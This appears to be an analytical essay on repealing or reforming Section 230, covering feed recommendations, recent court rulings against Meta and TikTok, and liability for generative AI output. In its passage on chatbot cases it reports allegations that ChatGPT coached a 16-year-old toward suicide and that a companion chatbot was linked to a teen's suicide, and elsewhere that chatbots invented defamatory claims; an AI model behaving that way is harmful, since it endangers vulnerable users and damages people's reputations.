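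A legal test would work better if it depended on how a feed ranks posts rather than how the company advertises it, since the company could simply change the advertisement. The test could cover software that ranks posts by predicting how each user will respond. That would include most of TikTok and leave out chronological feeds, but search engines and shopping sites make similar predictions, and Congress would have to decide whether to cover them too. It would also have to consider unknown writers and musicians, who depend on recommendations to find an audience.

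"Demonstrable harm" is harder to define. Lanier and colleagues give two examples, the spread of child sexual abuse material and the mental health effects of engagement-based feeds. The abuse material is already illegal, and the victim is easy to identify. A plaintiff claiming mental health effects would have to show that the feed's ranking caused them, which researchers have not yet done. If the harm came from lawful posts, the plaintiff would also face a constitutional problem.

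In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent challenges to Florida and Texas laws limiting platforms' moderation back to the lower courts. The majority explained that a platform engages in expression when it compiles other people's posts into a feed according to its own standards, but did not decide whether this applies to an algorithm that responds only to users' behavior. That open question might leave room for Stanger's law, but most large platforms combine predictions of engagement with rules about content, so few feeds would clearly fall into that category.

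A law that only withdrew Section 230's defense for recommended posts would have a good chance of surviving a constitutional challenge. Plaintiffs would still have to prove a claim that the law already recognizes, such as defamation. No company has a constitutional right to Section 230, and newspapers are liable for libel even though they have full First Amendment protection. A law that made companies liable for recommending lawful but enraging posts would probably fail. Keller argues that legislators cannot get around the First Amendment by regulating amplification instead of speech, and the Ninth Circuit has blocked parts of a California law on the design of children's services for a similar reason. The narrower law would therefore not cover most of the content that Stanger blames for polarization.

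### What plaintiffs can already win

One appeals court has already reached much the same result without action by Congress. Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old from Pennsylvania, died after attempting a "blackout challenge" from a video that TikTok had recommended to her. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit relied on *Moody* to reason that a feed that is the platform's own expression is not just somebody else's content, so Section 230 did not bar claims over the recommendation. The court suggested that the answer might have been different if Anderson had searched for the video. This distinction is close to the one Stanger draws between hosting and amplification.

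Under *Moody*, choosing what to remove is also expression, so a broad reading of *Anderson* could leave very little of Section 230. The Fourth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion from *Anderson* in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), a suit by the daughter of a man killed in the 2015 Charleston church shooting. It held that Section 230 protected Facebook's ranking of the racist material that she said had radicalized the gunman.

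Other plaintiffs have avoided the dispute by suing over a company's own statements and product design. New Mexico accused Meta of misleading people about the dangers to children on its platforms. The New Mexico Department of Justice says it deliberately did not sue Meta as a publisher. In March 2026 a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, $375 million in total. The judge had told jurors to count the minors who used the platform because they did not know the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had known, which did not require any particular post to be unlawful.

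Recommendations were still an important part of the case. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) cites an internal Meta document from 2019, which reported that 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers. This is better evidence of harm from amplification than most of what Stanger uses, though it concerns recommendations of accounts rather than of angry posts.

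In August the judge, Bryan Biedscheid, also ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million, according to Michigan Public's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). Of that, $420 million will fund treatment for young people. Meta must also limit how long teenagers use Facebook and Instagram each month and restrict their notifications. Meta told Fox Business that it would appeal (*New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections*).

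In California, also in March, a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman's health by designing their services to be addictive. The award was only $6 million, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, but thousands of similar suits are pending. In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict. Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

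In October, a judge in a separate New Mexico case ordered Meta to pay a much larger sum, $25 billion, for misleading Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech. Hendricks (2026) reports in *'No corporation is too powerful'* that the jury had counted nearly 44 million violations and that the full penalty would have been about $219 billion. All these awards could be reduced or overturned on appeal, but for now they contradict Stanger's view that Section 230 lets companies "do as they please".

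Section 230 still blocks part of this litigation. In the consolidated federal cases against Meta and other companies, the trial judge found that it placed "a fairly significant limitation" on claims by states and school districts, because many of the features at issue involved publishing other people's content. Meta appealed to have more of the claims dismissed. On August 10, the Ninth Circuit (2026) dismissed that appeal (No. 24-7032), ruling that Section 230 is only a defense to liability, so Meta must wait for a final judgment to appeal as of right. EPIC, a privacy group that supported the plaintiffs, notes in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) that the court did not decide how far the law protects Meta's design choices.

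The ruling removes less protection than some of its critics suggest. A trial judge can still dismiss a case at the start under Section 230, which is the protection small sites rely on most. But they can no longer appeal immediately when a judge wrongly lets a case continue. The Tenth Circuit has followed the same rule since 2016.

Repealing Section 230 would allow the design claims that judges have blocked, at least where state law recognizes them. It would matter even more to people like Kenneth Zeran, who lost in court even though he had complained to AOL. A teenager with a feed full of lawful posts about dieting would gain less. She can already sue over design or deception, and even without Section 230 she would have to prove that the company broke another law and that the violation made her ill.

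## Does the argument carry over to generative AI?

Only part of the argument carries over. Repeal would matter for AI-made posts that users upload and feeds then spread, because Section 230 still protects the platform in most courts. It would probably change little for chatbots, because Congress wrote the law for services that carry other people's words, and a chatbot generates its own. Stanger's predictions about training data and elections have weaker support than her worry about who is responsible for AI-made falsehoods.

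### Stanger's claims about AI

Stanger mainly argues that AI has overtaken reform plans such as the one from the Bollinger and Stone commission. The commission had assumed that any fixed rules would soon be obsolete and that self-regulation alone was too weak. It proposed bodies that would notify platforms of hateful content and punish those that did not comply. Stanger compares this to the European Union's approach, which accepts that nobody can stop every harmful post at its source and tries to have platforms remove such posts before they go viral. She thinks the spread of open models makes such oversight hopeless. Meta released its LLaMA model to selected users in 2023, and four days later somebody uploaded it to the message board 4chan, where anyone could get it.

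Stanger may be right that automated falsehoods would overwhelm a notice system. But courts are slower than agencies and handle one complaint at a time, so lawsuits would not keep up either. A better argument for repeal is that the threat of liability might lead platforms to limit the spread of doubtful posts without any official reading them. However, an invented story about election fraud often defames nobody in particular. Her plan is also closer to the commission's than her criticism suggests. Another of the commission's premises was that a recommender system's results are distinct from the posts and deserve less First Amendment protection, and "repeal and renew" makes much the same distinction.

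In her testimony, Stanger said that some AI investors had "apparently planned" on Section 230 covering AI reworkings of human content. She thought they could adapt, since AI makes its money mainly by raising productivity, not through "the ability to evade paying for creative content". She is probably right that they can adapt. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing in 2023, "I don't think Section 230 is even the right framework", according to Semafor. But repeal would not make AI companies pay artists, because that is a matter of copyright.

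Small sites can already use the AI moderation that Stanger recommends without losing their immunity. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) explains that in *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a federal court in California agreed with X that Section 230 still protected the company when it moderated with AI.

### Who develops what a model writes?

Section 230 does not protect a company from liability for content it helped to develop, because helping makes the company an information content provider. This rule is hard to apply because almost any website helps to develop its users' posts in some sense, even if only by offering a text box.

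The Ninth Circuit gave the most influential answer in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), holding that a site develops unlawful content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Roommates.com, a site for finding roommates, asked users their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to match them. It had no immunity for that part of its service because it had written the questions and required users to answer them. It kept its immunity for a box where users could add comments in their own words, even though some comments were discriminatory.

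Under this material-contribution test, a chatbot that invents a theft has supplied the part that makes the statement defamatory. Christopher Cox, who wrote the law with Ron Wyden, said in 2023 that if ChatGPT creates unlawful content, "Section 230 will not be a defense", as quoted in Reason's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. Wyden has taken the same view. Their opinion does not bind courts, which interpret the text Congress passed, but the text supports the same conclusion. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar point during the *Gonzalez* argument, saying that AI can generate content that "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content", as quoted in GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*.

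The argument that Section 230 covers generative AI is based on seeing the model as a neutral tool. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at Katten, argue that the output depends on what the user types, and that the tool works the same way whether or not the user's purpose is lawful. Supporters could add that a model recombines text other people wrote, a little like a search engine showing an extract from a page.

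This is a reasonable argument when the user supplies the lie. Someone who asks for an advertisement with a fake celebrity endorsement has decided what will be false about it. The argument is much weaker when someone asks an innocent question and the model makes up a crime, because no one else supplied the accusation. Summaries fall between the two. If software accurately reports that three reviewers accused a restaurant of poisoning them, the accusation came from the reviewers. If it merges their complaints into a new claim, the company has probably contributed something of its own.

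Some scholars doubt that the existing categories fit. The law professor Eric Goldman has suggested that courts might treat the model and the user as "some kind of co-creators". The legal scholar Jess Miers told Reason that AI will eventually need its own form of immunity, because it is hard to justify liability when a company took reasonable precautions and a user deliberately got around them. The Institute for Family Studies' *Learning from Section 230* argues the opposite, that granting immunity early decides who will have the power to resist later corrections, and that Congress should not repeat the mistake with AI. Both arguments are about what Congress should do next, and neither gives much reason to think that the 1996 law already covers what a chatbot makes up.

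### What the courts have decided

The clearest rulings so far concern advertising. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest sued over cryptocurrency scam ads that used his likeness. Meta invoked Section 230, but Judge P. Casey Pitts refused to dismiss the case because Meta's part in optimizing and generating the ads raised questions of fact. The case has since moved to discovery, according to American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout*.

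In two March 2026 rulings, Judge Richard Seeborg treated claims about Meta's generative AI tools differently from claims about its targeting and amplification. Both cases concerned Facebook and Instagram ads for Chinese penny stocks, and Meta invoked Section 230 in both. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors who had lost money said that scammers used Meta's generative AI tools to make the ads, some of which appeared to show Kevin O'Leary of *Shark Tank*. Seeborg did not dismiss the case under Section 230. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, financial professionals said that the ads falsely showed them endorsing the stocks, but they based their claims against Meta on its targeting and amplification of the ads. Seeborg called this "nothing more than an averment of facilitation", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk*, and dismissed the complaint with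 permission to amend it.

*Bouck* is a limited victory for plaintiffs. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so Seeborg did not find that Meta's software wrote anything fraudulent. Baran and colleagues also think he was wrong to treat a tool that responds to advertisers' instructions as a contributor. In June the court dismissed the investors' case because federal securities law overrode their claims, according to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog. Repealing Section 230 would not have saved their case. It would have helped the plaintiffs in *Suddeth* more, because Section 230 blocked their claims about amplification.

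The chatbot cases have mostly concerned questions other than Section 230. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an attachment to a chatbot character. The judge let most of the claims proceed and was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Accounts differ on whether the company invoked Section 230. An expert told Fortune (2025) that it had not, while Semafor reports that it had and that the judge did not directly address the defense. Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* says the judge rejected it. The companies settled in 2026, so no appeals court will review the ruling.

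OpenAI has been less consistent than Altman's Senate answer suggests. Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had coached their 16-year-old son Adam toward suicide. In its answer that November, OpenAI argued that Section 230 barred the claims, NBC News reported. *Raine v. OpenAI* is now among 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco. According to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), a central question there is whether ChatGPT is a service, as OpenAI maintains, or a product, which would expose the company to strict liability for defects. A Section 230 defense is "highly unlikely" to succeed for AI companies, according to an analysis in the National Law Review.

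A widow has also sued OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) write in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the claims resemble those that states had brought against Meta. Section 230 has not kept people from suing AI companies, though these suits could still fail.

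A German court, the Regional Court of Munich, issued a temporary injunction against Google after its AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, falsely linked two publishers to scams. Techdirt reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own content because they drew connections that appeared in none of the linked sources. The ruling has no force in the United States, and German law has no Section 230, but an American judge applying the material-contribution test could reason in much the same way.

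Congress could also settle the matter without repeal. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 1993, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. It would have removed the immunity from claims that involved a service's own use or provision of generative AI, while keeping the protection for good-faith removal of posts. It lapsed when that Congress ended. A bill like this counts against Stanger's claim that AI makes reform too weak, because it would cover chatbots and AI advertising tools while preserving Wikipedia's protection for human contributions. However, it would not make a platform liable for spreading a fake that a user had made elsewhere, and her argument for going further is strongest there.

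### One accusation, three routes

Suppose a false claim that a plumber stole $5,000 from a customer reaches the public in three ways. The table shows whom the plumber could sue with a realistic chance of getting past Section 230 or its replacement. He would still have to prove defamation.

| How the claim spreads | Today | After full repeal | Under "repeal and renew" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user types it and a site hosts it | The user | The user, and the site if it knew or had reason to know | The user |
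| A user makes a fake video with AI and a feed recommends it | The user, and the platform in some courts | The user, and the platform if it knew or had reason to know | The user, and the platform for recommending it |
| A chatbot states it in answer to a question | Probably the chatbot's developer | The chatbot's developer | Probably the chatbot's developer |

The entries for full repeal assume distributor liability and not the stricter rule from *Prodigy*.

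If the user made the fake video with another company's AI software, the platform is still carrying someone else's information, as it would be with a typed post. Under *M.P. v. Meta*, Section 230 would protect the platform's recommendation of the video in the Fourth Circuit, but under *Anderson v. TikTok* it might not in the Third. The platform's position is worse if its own AI tool helped write the accusation, as the *Bouck* plaintiffs alleged. If another company made the tool, that company could also be sued, but it would argue that the user chose the lie.

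Repeal would make the most practical difference here. AI lets one person produce a convincing fake in minutes under a false name, so the plumber may never find out whom to sue. The platform is easy to find, and repeal would give it a reason to stop recommending the video after a complaint. "Repeal and renew" would target this problem more precisely than full repeal, because the site could still host ordinary posts safely. But the plumber might still lose if the replacement law protected platforms that could not have known the video was false, and the proposal does not specify what a platform would need to know.

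With the chatbot, repeal would mainly remove a defense that is already likely to fail. The plumber's bigger problem would be defamation law. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. OpenAI argued that the journalist knew the claim was false and that its terms warned users about errors, according to Ballard Spahr (2024). A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, and the company did not need Section 230 to win. A plumber whose customers believed the chatbot and canceled their bookings would have a stronger case than Walters, with or without Section 230.

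### Would repeal improve training data?

Stanger's most original claim is that American AI needs the repeal of Section 230. "Social media could be a business success even if its content was nonsense," Stanger told Congress, but "AI cannot." She argues that feeds built for attention produce huge amounts of poor text, that a model can handle only so much of it, and that a society that communicates badly will have worse AI.

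*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!* (2025), by Xing, Hong and colleagues, gives her some support. The researchers further trained four small existing language models on posts from X, giving some versions junk and others an equal amount of better material. They defined junk in two ways, as short posts with high engagement or as posts with sensational or superficial content. Under the engagement definition, as the share of junk rose from zero to 100%, a reasoning score fell from 74.9 to 57.2 and a score for handling long texts fell from 84.4 to 52.3. Further training on clean data repaired only some of the damage. A post's popularity also predicted the harm better than its length did, which fits Stanger's suspicion of engagement itself.

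But developers choose their training data, and filtering works. Penedo and colleagues (2024) built the FineWeb datasets from public web pages and used a classifier to pick out educational text. Models trained on that selection did markedly better on tests of knowledge and reasoning than models trained on the broader collection. The experiment on X posts is a good argument for filtering, but it does not show that the supply of good text is running out or that Section 230 is responsible for the bad text.

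Models have also improved enormously since Stanger testified, with Section 230 still in force. Her warning implied that poor data would hold American AI back, and there is little sign of that, though no one can test whether models would have improved faster with better public conversation. Repeal could also make the training data worse. If small forums closed to avoid lawsuits, developers would lose discussions among hobbyists and specialists, which are probably more useful for training than viral posts.

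### Did AI disinformation damage elections?

Stanger warned in April 2024 that holding that year's elections with Section 230 intact, and with "the possibilities for automated disinformation unlimited", would arm America's enemies. Studies of that year's elections found less damage than she feared. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world (*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, 2024). They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and judged that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Stockwell and colleagues (2024), at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, found no evidence that AI disinformation had measurably changed the American result, but cautioned that the data were limited and that AI fakes had inflamed political debate.

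These findings are evidence against her prediction for 2024, but they are much weaker evidence about later elections, because the tools are now far better and campaigns use them far more. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026) reports a count of $187 million spent promoting such ads in the November 2026 midterms, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024. Republican-affiliated groups accounted for about 90% of the ads. The $187 million figure measures spending rather than effects on votes, and it includes harmless uses such as replacing stock footage.

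The midterm ads also differ from the threat Stanger described. She was concerned with foreign enemies and feeds that make lies go viral for free, but domestic political groups paid to show voters much of this material. A candidate defamed by a fake ad can already sue the group that bought it, although public figures must prove that the group knew the ad was false or recklessly ignored the truth. Repeal would make the platform a possible defendant too. That could get a fake taken down before election day, whereas a verdict years later would be useless to the candidate. Repeal would also let campaigns pressure platforms into dropping accurate ads, since a platform could rarely check a disputed claim in the last week of a race.
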